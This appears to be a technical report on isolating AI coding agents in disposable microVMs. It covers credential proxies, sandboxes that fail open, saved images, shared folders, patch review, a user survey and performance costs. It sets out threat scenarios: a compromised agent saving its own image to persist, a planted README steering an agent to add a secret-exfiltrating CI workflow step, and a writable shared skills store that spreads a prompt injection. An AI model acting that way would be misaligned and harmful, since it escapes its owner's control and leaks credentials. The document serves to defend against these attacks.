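GitLab's sandbox for agents on its build machines, which is not a credential proxy, fails open by default. If the sandbox can't start, the job runs without it, and only a warning in the log shows that the network rules don't apply. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab still can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because the image may contain a different program with the sandbox's name.

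Tracekit Box fails closed if its signer is missing or stops, though Ghosh includes an option to start it without a signer and record nothing. The daemon stops the guest if it can't save a record of a secret's use, but it can queue up to 4,096 records, so some requests on connections that are already open may get through first. Ghosh's end-to-end tests confirm only that the daemon refuses to start without a signer, so an owner should also stop the signer during a trial job and see what happens.

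Restarts need the same kind of test, because Docker's block on ping traffic disappeared after one. Docker published this flaw as CVE-2026-12539.

### Properties to test in any credential proxy

An owner can check these properties with a dummy key, two guests and a test server:

- The approved host receives the key, while the guest's files and environment variables contain only the placeholder.
- No other host receives the key, and neither does any other part of a request to the approved host.
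- If a kit or settings file names a new destination, the proxy withholds the key until the owner approves it.
- A placeholder from one guest does not work in another.
- If the test server repeats the key in its reply, the guest receives a masked copy.
- The log names the credential and the destination for every use, and never contains the key.
- Requests fail while the policy service is down.
- Every result is the same after a restart and after an upgrade.

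## Whether deleting the machine undoes the damage

If an attacker takes over a guest despite the network rules and the credential proxy, the owner can still delete the guest and start another. Deletion removes everything stored inside the guest but doesn't affect anything that has already left it, including files the agent has written to the owner's project folder.

### A read-only base and a writable layer

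A disposable guest usually starts from a base image, a file that contains an operating system and its tools. The guest can read the image but can't change it. Its changes go to a separate writable layer, and an overlay filesystem presents the image and the layer as one disk. When a program edits a file from the base image, the overlay copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. To get a clean machine, the owner deletes the writable layer and starts the next guest from the same image with an empty layer.

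Tracekit Box uses two of these pairs. Ghosh builds the first from a public container image, which supplies the operating system, and keeps its writable layer in the guest's memory, so changes to the system disappear when the guest stops. A large installation uses up that memory, and a guest has only 2 GiB by default. The second pair holds the project and consists of a read-only copy of the owner's files and a writable disk that starts empty. Tracekit Box can find everything the agent changed in the project by reading that disk alone.

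A known starting point is not always a safe one. If the base image already contains malware, every new guest will contain it too.

### What deletion removes

Deleting the guest and its writable layers removes:

- malware, including any program set to start with the guest
- altered tools, such as a replaced copy of Git
- secrets that a program left in a log or temporary file
- saved notes in which a planted instruction could steer the next job.

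Deleting the machine can't recover data that has already left it, such as the tokens the Nx script uploaded, or remove an account that the agent added to a GitHub repository. The owner has to revoke stolen credentials and reverse changes on each outside service.

Programs in a local Docker sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, where it can remain after the sandbox is deleted. Docker therefore advises owners who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting anything on the host.

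Deletion also destroys evidence. An owner who suspects an attack should revoke the credentials first, then copy the guest's writable disk before deleting it. In Tracekit Box, changes outside the project vanish as soon as the guest stops, but the host keeps its record of connections and uses of secrets.

### The dispute over keeping the machine

An agent that starts every job on a clean machine has to install the project's dependencies again. In January 2026 the cloud company Fly.io launched Sprites, virtual machines that keep their disks until the owner deletes them. Mackey's *Code And Let Live* (2026), the launch post, declared ephemeral sandboxes "obsolete". Fly.io had sold such sandboxes for years, and Mackey admits to selling the replacement. The post makes four main arguments:

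- Developers don't build a new environment for every change they make, so agents shouldn't have to either.
- Owners of disposable sandboxes set up outside databases and storage just to keep an agent's data from one job to the next.
- Providers limit how long a sandbox can run. Mackey guesses that 99% of agent runs need less than 15 minutes, but some work, such as testing examples against a live service one at a time, can take much longer.
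- An agent on a lasting machine can read the logs of the application it built and repair errors as users encounter them.

Mackey supports these points with examples from Fly.io but does not measure whether agents do better work on durable machines.

The owner of a damaged Sprite can restore a checkpoint, an earlier saved state of the disk, in about a second. This works well for the accidents Mackey describes, such as a bad package installation or a mistyped deletion, because the owner notices the problem and knows roughly when it began. But malware can stay hidden for weeks, and the owner then has to guess which checkpoint is clean. Fly.io's preinstalled copy of Claude Code also makes checkpoints without asking, so the latest ones may well contain the infection.

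*The Design & Implementation of Sprites* (2026), a second post from Fly.io, reveals another limit. The owner's programs run in a container inside the virtual machine, and the software that makes and restores checkpoints runs outside the container but in the same virtual machine. This lets Fly.io restore a checkpoint without restarting the whole machine, but hostile code that had escaped the container could survive the restore or interfere with it. Deleting the Sprite and creating another would remove that code, and takes only a second or two.

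A durable machine also accumulates data worth stealing. According to Willison, Claude signs in to the owner's Anthropic account the first time it runs on a Sprite, and later sessions continue from the same state. That login could therefore still be on the machine if the agent reads a malicious README a month later.

Docker Sandboxes resembles Sprites in that a sandbox keeps its packages and files when it stops. Docker deletes them only when the owner removes the sandbox. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* suggests keeping one sandbox per project and reusing it across tasks.

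A new machine for each job is better for an agent that may be hostile. Mackey is right that repeatedly reinstalling dependencies is wasteful, but an owner can avoid most of it by starting each job from a clean image that already contains them.

### How a saved image can preserve an infection

SideKernel is a compromise between disposable and durable machines. It starts a new microVM each time, but if the owner installs tools and types `save` inside the guest, all later guests start with those changes. Prasakis took the idea from a survey respondent who described a "golden image" preloaded with tools.

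Suppose a dependency in the running example contains a script that alters the guest's copy of Git. The owner doesn't notice, installs a useful tool in the same guest, and types `save`. Every later guest will start with the altered Git, even one for a different project. Deleting those guests won't remove it because it is now in the image they start from.

The agent itself might also save the image. SideKernel requires approval on the host before it restores network access or copies in a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but Prasakis describes no such requirement for `save`. If there is none, a compromised agent could make its own changes permanent. Requiring the owner to run the command on the host would prevent this.

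| Design | What the next job starts with | How to return to a clean state |
|---|---|---|
| Tracekit Box | The original image and a new copy of the project | Happens with every new guest |
| SideKernel | The standard image plus the owner's saved changes | Discard the saved changes |
| Docker Sandboxes | The same guest, if the owner reuses it | Remove the guest and create another |
| Sprites | The same machine, if the owner reuses it | Delete the machine and create another |

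Other products save a guest as a snapshot. According to microsandbox's documentation, *Snapshots*, its snapshots contain changes to the disk but not the guest's memory or running programs. They therefore leave out malware that exists only in memory, but can include malware on the disk that runs when the machine starts. Docker's cloud service can also save the memory, so that a new guest resumes in less than a second, but any malicious program that was running would resume too.

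Snapshots can also preserve secrets. When an owner moves a Docker sandbox between a computer and the cloud, the snapshot includes any credentials an agent saved when it signed in from inside the guest. Docker tells owners to remove those credentials before moving the sandbox.

A safer way to make an image is to build it from a written list of steps. Novita AI offers both templates built this way and snapshots of used machines. After an attack, the owner can rebuild from the list instead of searching a saved image for malware. The list should name exact package versions known to be good, because a rebuild could otherwise install the same malicious package again. LangChain advises customers who want to verify an image to scan it and then build from that exact version, identified by a digest (a fingerprint of its contents).

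### Shared folders, clones and patches

The agent's work has to leave the guest before the owner deletes it. The table compares three ways to return it.

| | Live shared folder | Private clone | Reviewed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | SideKernel; Docker's direct mount | Docker's clone mode | Tracekit Box |
| When changes reach the owner's files | Immediately | When the owner merges or checks out the agent's branch | When the owner applies the patch |
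| Can the agent change the host's Git hooks? | Yes, if the folder contains them | No | No |
| Can the agent read a `.env` file in the project? | Yes | Yes | No, the guest's copy leaves it out |

#### A live shared folder

With a live folder, the owner can watch the agent's edits appear in an editor. The virtual machine does not protect that folder, and Prasakis accepts the risk that an agent may read, change or destroy anything in it. Deleting the virtual machine does not undo those changes. Git can restore earlier versions of the files, but the agent may also have damaged the Git history if that history is in the same folder. A copy of the repository outside the folder protects against that.

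The damage can also extend beyond the shared folder through hard links, which give one file several names. Some package managers use them to share one copy of a package among several projects. An agent that edits a hard-linked file in the shared folder also changes it under its other names. Docker warns that its filesystem rules don't prevent this, because they check only the path inside the shared folder.

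#### A private clone

In clone mode, Docker gives the guest read-only access to the owner's repository, and the agent works on its own copy. The owner fetches the agent's branch, compares it with the main branch, and merges it if the changes look right. Fetching alone doesn't change the owner's working files.

The clone prevents the agent from changing the original repository, but the agent can still read every file under the repository's top folder, including files that Git ignores, such as `.env`. Docker states that the settings in `.git/config` stay on the host, but the read-only folder includes `.git`, so an agent could presumably read a token stored there.

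The owner must collect the work before deleting the guest. Docker can't fetch from a stopped sandbox, and removing the sandbox deletes any commits that the owner has not fetched and the agent has not pushed elsewhere.

#### A reviewed patch

The guest in Tracekit Box has no access to the owner's folder. After it stops, it returns its work only as a patch, a text file that lists changes to other files. This gives the owner the most control, but the owner can't see the edits as they are made, and any useful file outside the project folder is lost.

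If the agent is hostile, a clone or a patch is safer than a live folder. The patch design also keeps credential files from the agent, but Tracekit Box identifies these files by name, so it could miss a secret in an oddly named file.

### Files that run on the host later

Development tools run commands they find in project files as if the owner had asked for them, and with the owner's permissions. By adding commands to these files, a compromised agent can get code to run on the host without escaping from the virtual machine, even after the owner has deleted the machine. Docker lists the main types of these files.

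| File | When its commands can run |
|---|---|
| Git hooks, scripts attached to Git actions | When the owner commits, pushes or uses certain other Git commands |
| Build files, such as `package.json` or a Makefile | When the owner builds the project or installs its dependencies |
| Editor tasks | When the owner opens the project |
| Settings for an AI agent | When the owner starts the agent |
| CI workflows, which test or publish code automatically | When someone pushes the code to a service such as GitHub |

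Docker advises owners to treat these files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Git hooks need a separate check because they are in the `.git` folder, which `git diff` doesn't show. Opening a live folder in an editor to review it can start a task before the owner has read the file that defines it. With a clone or a patch, the owner can read the changes before they reach the project folder.

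Ordinary source code can be dangerous too. If the owner runs the repaired test on the host, the agent's code runs there with the owner's permissions. It is safer to run the test in another disposable guest that holds no credentials.

### The skills store that Docker's sandboxes share

A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent uses for a particular task. Docker's *Share agent skills* describes an experimental store of skills on the host, which new sandboxes share by default if they run a supported agent. The store remains when the owner deletes a sandbox.

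By default, sandboxes can only read the store. An owner can choose `readwrite` when creating a sandbox, and an agent in that sandbox can then change skills that all the others use. Docker warns that read-only sandboxes will load the changed skills too. An attacker could use this to make a successful prompt injection last, because agents in other sandboxes would read the attacker's text as part of their own instructions.

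According to Docker, an edit to an existing skill takes effect immediately in running sandboxes, while a new skill reaches them the next time they start. The store doesn't run anything on the host by itself.

Owners should keep the read-only setting, or use `off` for a job that doesn't need skills. Docker applies the setting only when it creates a sandbox, so an owner who tightens the default must also recreate older sandboxes. After an attack on a sandbox with write access, the owner should delete the shared skills and reinstall them from a trusted source.

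### How Tracekit Box applies a patch

Ghosh never runs Git's own patch command on the owner's project. The `tkbox apply` command works on a stopped guest and follows a stricter procedure:

1. The host takes the patch it saved when the guest stopped. A program inside the guest prepared that patch, so the host treats it as hostile.
2. A strict parser reads the patch and rejects any file path that leads outside the project.
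3. Git reads the same patch in an empty folder. If Git would change a file that the parser did not find, Tracekit Box refuses the patch. This prevents an attacker from showing one change to the checks and making another.
4. Tracekit Box builds the new files in a temporary area. It runs Git there without the owner's settings, so the patch can't start any hooks or filters that the owner has installed.
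5. If the patch changes a sensitive file, Tracekit Box requires the owner to add `--allow-sensitive` to the command.
6. The signer decides on each file. It receives the file's path, a fingerprint of its new contents and its permissions, and learns whether the patch would delete it. If the signer refuses one file, Tracekit Box writes none of them.
7. Tracekit Box checks that the owner's files have not changed in the meantime, then writes each new file itself. It refuses to write through a folder that is really a link to another place.

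Fuzzing found patches that Ghosh's parser read differently from Git. Patches use the name `/dev/null` to mark a file as new or deleted, but if a certain extra line is missing, Git treats the name as an ordinary file called `dev/null`. Tracekit Box now refuses patches that lack the line. A later review found a gap involving Git hooks, which an owner can keep outside `.git`, so Tracekit Box now also refuses to write to the hooks folder named in the owner's global Git settings.

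The procedure has no rollback. If the disk fills up halfway through step 7, Tracekit Box lists the files it has already written but does not restore the old versions. An owner should therefore commit any unfinished work before applying a patch, so that Git can undo the patch if it is only partly applied.

#### A patch that also changes a CI workflow

Suppose the repository's owner in the running example wants to review the fix as a patch before anything goes to GitHub. The patch changes the code that made the test fail and `.github/workflows/test.yml`, which defines how GitHub runs the project's tests. The agent may have had a good reason to change the workflow, such as an outdated version number. But workflows often have access to a project's secrets, so the planted README could have included instructions to add a step that sends them to the attacker.

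Tracekit Box classes workflows as sensitive, so `tkbox apply` doesn't accept the patch without the extra option. The owner reads the changes with `tkbox diff` and has two choices:

- If the workflow change is necessary and harmless, the owner runs the command again with `--allow-sensitive`. The signer still has to approve both files. The option doesn't name a particular file, so the owner should first check the patch for other sensitive changes.
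- If the change is suspicious or unnecessary, the owner leaves the patch unapplied. Tracekit Box can't restart a stopped guest, so the owner has to copy the fix by hand or give the job to a new agent. A suspicious workflow is also a reason to distrust the fix.

Ghosh's list of sensitive files also covers editor tasks, Git's own settings files, credential files and Tracekit Box's configuration. It leaves out `package.json`, Makefiles and the `.claude` folder, all of which Docker warns about, so owners need to check those themselves. Ghosh's end-to-end test of `tkbox apply` wrote one harmless new file and did not try a sensitive one.

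The procedure covers only files that return to the host. If the agent pushes its branch to GitHub through the proxy, the push includes the workflow change, which could run there before the owner has seen it. GitHub requires a separate permission to change workflow files, so the owner can prevent this by leaving that permission out of the agent's token.

Ghosh also provides a GitHub Action, which runs the agent on GitHub's machines and applies the patch automatically. It never uses `--allow-sensitive`, so it can't apply a change to a workflow. The included example splits the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a guest and has the model API key. The second runs the code the agent wrote, such as the repaired test, and has no secrets. The third has the token that can write to the repository, but runs none of the repository's code.

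## What the arrangement costs its users

The user of a disposable virtual machine has to build its image, list the sites it may contact, set up its credentials in the host proxy and review its patches. Anyone who finds this too much trouble can run the agent without a sandbox, which removes these protections.

### Who uses a sandbox, and why others don't

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, and 68 of them used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

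| Reason for never using a sandbox | People | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
| Knew of no good option | 11 | 31.4% |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is enough | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

Prasakis looked for the usability problems that keep people from adopting sandboxes, but most of the non-users had never got far enough to encounter them. They would not start using a more convenient sandbox unless someone told them about it or their agent turned it on by default. Not everyone who reported never using a sandbox was unprotected, since seven of them relied on a built-in one.

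Effort mattered more to people who had tried a sandbox. Six of the seven who had stopped using one said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight disliked setting up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with networking. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

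These numbers are a rough guide at best. Prasakis recruited people through his own professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He expects real adoption to be well below 38.2%. He also wrote most of the answer options, which may have steered people towards problems he already had in mind.

### Five sandboxes on 23 tests

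Prasakis turned the three most common groups of difficulties into 23 tests and ran them on five microVM sandboxes for Macs. A sixth, VibeBox, qualified for the comparison, but he couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs.

A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward. A workaround, such as blocking the sandbox's traffic by hand in the host's firewall, counted as a failure. Every test had the same weight.

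| Sandbox | File sharing (9) | Networking (5) | Setting up the environment (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis developed SideKernel, chose the tests and scored them. He set the pass criteria before each round and published them, so others can repeat the tests, but the choice of tests still favours SideKernel. For example, two of the file-sharing tests involve copying between the Mac's clipboard and a Claude session, and only SideKernel passed them.

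One scoring decision helped his rivals instead. Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and SmolVM passed the test for opening a file outside the project by using commands typed on the host, which the test's written definition rules out. Under that definition, Docker Sandboxes would drop to 18 and SideKernel would win outright.

The total is a weak measure of protection because only five of the tests concern control over traffic or secrets: blocking all outgoing traffic, allowing a chosen site, seeing which sites the guest has looked up, storing the agent's own login outside the guest, and storing other secrets outside it. Docker Sandboxes passed all five, and each of the others passed two. For an owner who expects a hostile agent, these five tests matter far more than the clipboard test.

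### What SideKernel gives up for convenience

Prasakis allows some things by default where refusing them would get in the user's way. He openly accepts the risks of damage to the shared project folder and of hostile services on automatically forwarded ports. He reasons that users expect the folder to be shared because an agent on the host works the same way.

Some other conveniences carry risks that he doesn't list. Users can paste text from the guest's Claude session into the host, and a compromised agent could make that text a harmful command. SideKernel also copies the user's Claude skills and plugins into each guest, along with any private information they contain. The network stays open until someone uses the switch, and a saved image can carry an infection into later guests.

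SideKernel's prompt to approve access to other files on the Mac is a better compromise, because it adds little work and lets the user decide on one named file at a time.

### How long a guest takes to start

The best-known figures for Firecracker, about 125 milliseconds to boot and 3 MB of memory for each microVM, date from its early years. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a survey of computer systems, still cites them.

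*Nanvix* (2026) measured the time from a request to the first reply when the program that answers it isn't yet running, which is closer to what a user experiences. With Firecracker 1.12, the median over 1,000 attempts was 1,055 milliseconds, which included starting Linux, creating a network connection and launching a small web program. Starting from a saved snapshot cut this to 69 milliseconds. The researchers were presenting a faster system of their own, so they had little reason to tune Firecracker.

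A full virtual machine takes longer to start because it also has to run ordinary PC firmware and set up more emulated hardware. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured a startup time of about 6.5 seconds with QEMU.

Sandboxing code with kernel rules is much faster than running it in any virtual machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp that runs a trivial command in about 6 milliseconds, about 5 milliseconds longer than with no sandbox. Running the same command in a Docker container took about 44 times as long as in the sandbox.

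| What starts | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, no sandbox | 3.3 ms | *Nanvix* |
| Command under kernel rules | about 6 ms | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | *Nanvix* |
| gVisor | 161 ms | *Nanvix* |
| Firecracker, from scratch | 1,055 ms | *Nanvix* |
| Full virtual machine in QEMU | about 6,500 ms | *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* |

The rows come from different machines and tasks, so only large differences between them are informative. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of such measurements, argues that a credible comparison needs identical hardware and equal shares of processor and memory.

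The speed gap between kernel rules and a microVM matters most if every command gets its own sandbox. For an agent that runs 40 commands in a job, starting a new Firecracker guest for each would add about 42 seconds at the speed reported in *Nanvix*, or about 3 seconds if the guests start from snapshots. Using one guest for the whole job would add about a second, roughly as long as one reply from the model. Wang and Zheng assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

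#### Downloads and packages

Fetching software can take far longer than starting the guest. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image that wasn't yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, and downloading and unpacking the layer that held three Python packages took 15.0 of those seconds. When they restored a snapshot with one of those packages already in memory, the sandbox was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Their system uses containers, but a microVM also has to fetch its image and packages.

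An owner can't always predict which packages an image will need. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. The allowlist therefore often has to include a package registry, even when the image already contains many packages.

#### Tracekit Box's missing benchmarks

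Ghosh has not benchmarked Tracekit Box's start-up time, the speed of its proxy or the delay that the signer adds to each connection. The only timings come from one run of the end-to-end tests, in which a command in a running guest took 0.06 seconds, a request with a swapped secret 0.10 seconds, and a package installation 2.25 seconds. These timings suggest that the proxy doesn't noticeably slow ordinary work, but it could slow a job that opens thousands of connections.

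### Memory and processor time

The 3 MB memory figure for Firecracker covers only the monitor's process. The guest's kernel, the agent and its tools need much more. Fedora Magazine warns that the default memory allowance in its microVM setup is too small and may cause Linux to kill programs. Its example gives the guest 4 GB.

The host supplies memory only as programs in the guest use it, so a guest doesn't occupy its full allowance from the start. Wu, Liao and Gu explain in *Tide* (2026) that an agent is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then briefly needs much more memory to run a tool such as a compiler. When the tool exits, the guest has free memory again, but the host often can't reclaim it because the tool's data was in the same large blocks as the agent program's data.

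Tide keeps each tool's data in separate blocks and has the guest notify the host when the tool has finished. On six recorded tasks, this reduced the memory the host had to supply by 34% to 45%, depending on the agent program, and increased running time by 1% to 5%. These figures exclude memory already in use when each task began, so the percentage saving for a whole guest would be smaller. Tide also needs a modified guest kernel and a modified Firecracker, so it is more useful to a cloud provider than to someone with a laptop.

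Memory runs out quickly when several agents run together. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports tests of agents in Firecracker guests on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB. With no limit on how many agents ran at once, 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded. The best fixed limits that prevented every failure were two, six and eight agents at a time, respectively.

Processor time is less of a worry for a single owner. Calculations run at nearly full speed in a virtual machine, but sending and receiving data takes more processor time because the guest must repeatedly hand control to the host. *Nexus* (2026) found that uploading data to a storage service from inside a Firecracker guest took roughly twice as many processor cycles as uploading it directly from the host. But agents leave the processor idle most of the time. In one *TrEnv-X* (2025) example, a game-design agent used an average of 7% of the processor, with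 brief peaks above 40%.

gVisor avoids the virtual machine but has costs of its own. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20% to 40% more time to read files in sequence. Its agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model reply, so users would hardly notice the connection delay. A job that reads a large codebase again and again might suffer more from the slower files.

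Speed is a weak reason to avoid using a microVM for one agent on a machine with enough memory. In the survey, twice as many people complained about setup as about slowness.

### Programs and hardware that stop working

Some programs fail because the proxy reads their traffic, and others because the guest lacks a device or type of connection they need. Most of the entries below describe Tracekit Box, one of the strictest designs.

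| What fails | Why | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that accept only one particular certificate | On decrypted connections, they receive the proxy's certificate instead of the server's | Leave that host's traffic encrypted and bind no secret to it |
| Connections that encrypt the server's name | The proxy can't compare the name with the approved host, so it refuses | Turn the feature off in the program |
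| HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, on decrypted connections | The proxy supports only HTTP/1.1 there | Usually nothing, since most programs fall back to HTTP/1.1 |
| QUIC, a newer way to carry web traffic | It runs over UDP, which the guest can't send | Use ordinary HTTPS |
| Other UDP traffic, such as clock synchronisation | The guest has no network card, and the proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS | Run the tool outside the guest |
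| Programs that need a graphics processor | Firecracker doesn't give the guest one | Run that part of the job elsewhere |
| Hosts without hardware virtualisation | Firecracker needs it, and Tracekit Box has no weaker mode to fall back on | Use kernel rules, gVisor or a hosted service |

Programs that can use only HTTP/2, such as those built on the remote-call system gRPC, can't fall back to an older version. An owner can leave these programs' traffic encrypted, but then the proxy can't supply a credential.

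Khan found similar gaps during two weeks of using Docker Sandboxes. Network-tracing tools didn't work, and the guest couldn't use USB devices or hardware security keys. When the proxy blocked a web request, it returned an ordinary "forbidden" reply, and the download tool reported success because it had received an answer. An agent could mistake this for a fault with the website and keep trying, so the owner should tell it in advance what a blocked request looks like.

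In all five sandboxes that Prasakis tested, a program in the guest that was watching a file in a shared folder got no notification when he edited the file on the host. A test server that reloads after each edit may keep running old code as a result. An agent in SideKernel also can't test Mac applications, because the guest runs Linux.

### A laptop, a CI runner and a hosted service

#### A laptop

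The arrangement helps most on a laptop, which usually holds far more credentials and files than one job needs. Khan's laptop contained cloud credentials, login keys, access to a dozen server clusters and more than 20 repositories, but the sandbox exposed only one project folder.

The main burdens on the owner are setup work and memory use. Khan warns that running several sandboxes alongside a browser and Docker Desktop will strain a machine with 8 GB of memory. Adding a tool permanently meant editing the image's recipe, rebuilding the image, uploading it and recreating the sandbox, which is tolerable for a settled project but tedious during experimentation. On Linux, Fedora Magazine's setup also requires matching file owners between host and guest and adjusting the host's security labels, though a script can do this for each new project.

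#### A CI runner

A CI runner is a machine that builds or tests a project automatically. Hosted runners are usually new for each job, so they have no personal files for a virtual machine to protect. The benefit there is that the virtual machine keeps the agent away from the job's tokens, which may grant the right to change the repository. Tracekit Box works on GitHub's hosted Linux runners, where the full end-to-end test job took 66 seconds.

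Nobody can approve unlisted sites during an automatic job, so the allowlist has to be complete beforehand. A new runner has no stored image, so the job may have to download it each time. Many cloud machines are themselves virtual and don't offer hardware virtualisation, so owners who use their own runners need to check for it.

#### A hosted service

A hosted service keeps escaped code off the developer's computer and lets the agent keep working after the laptop is off. Docker says its cloud version offers 1 to 16 virtual processors and starts in the "low hundreds of milliseconds" (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*), but no published measurement supports the startup time.

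An owner who rents the virtual machines from a provider gives it the source code and usually the credentials, and can't inspect the boundary that protects them. Other customers' virtual machines may run on the same physical machine, so a separate kernel matters most in this setting. The provider needs memory for all of these virtual machines, and presumably charges customers for it.
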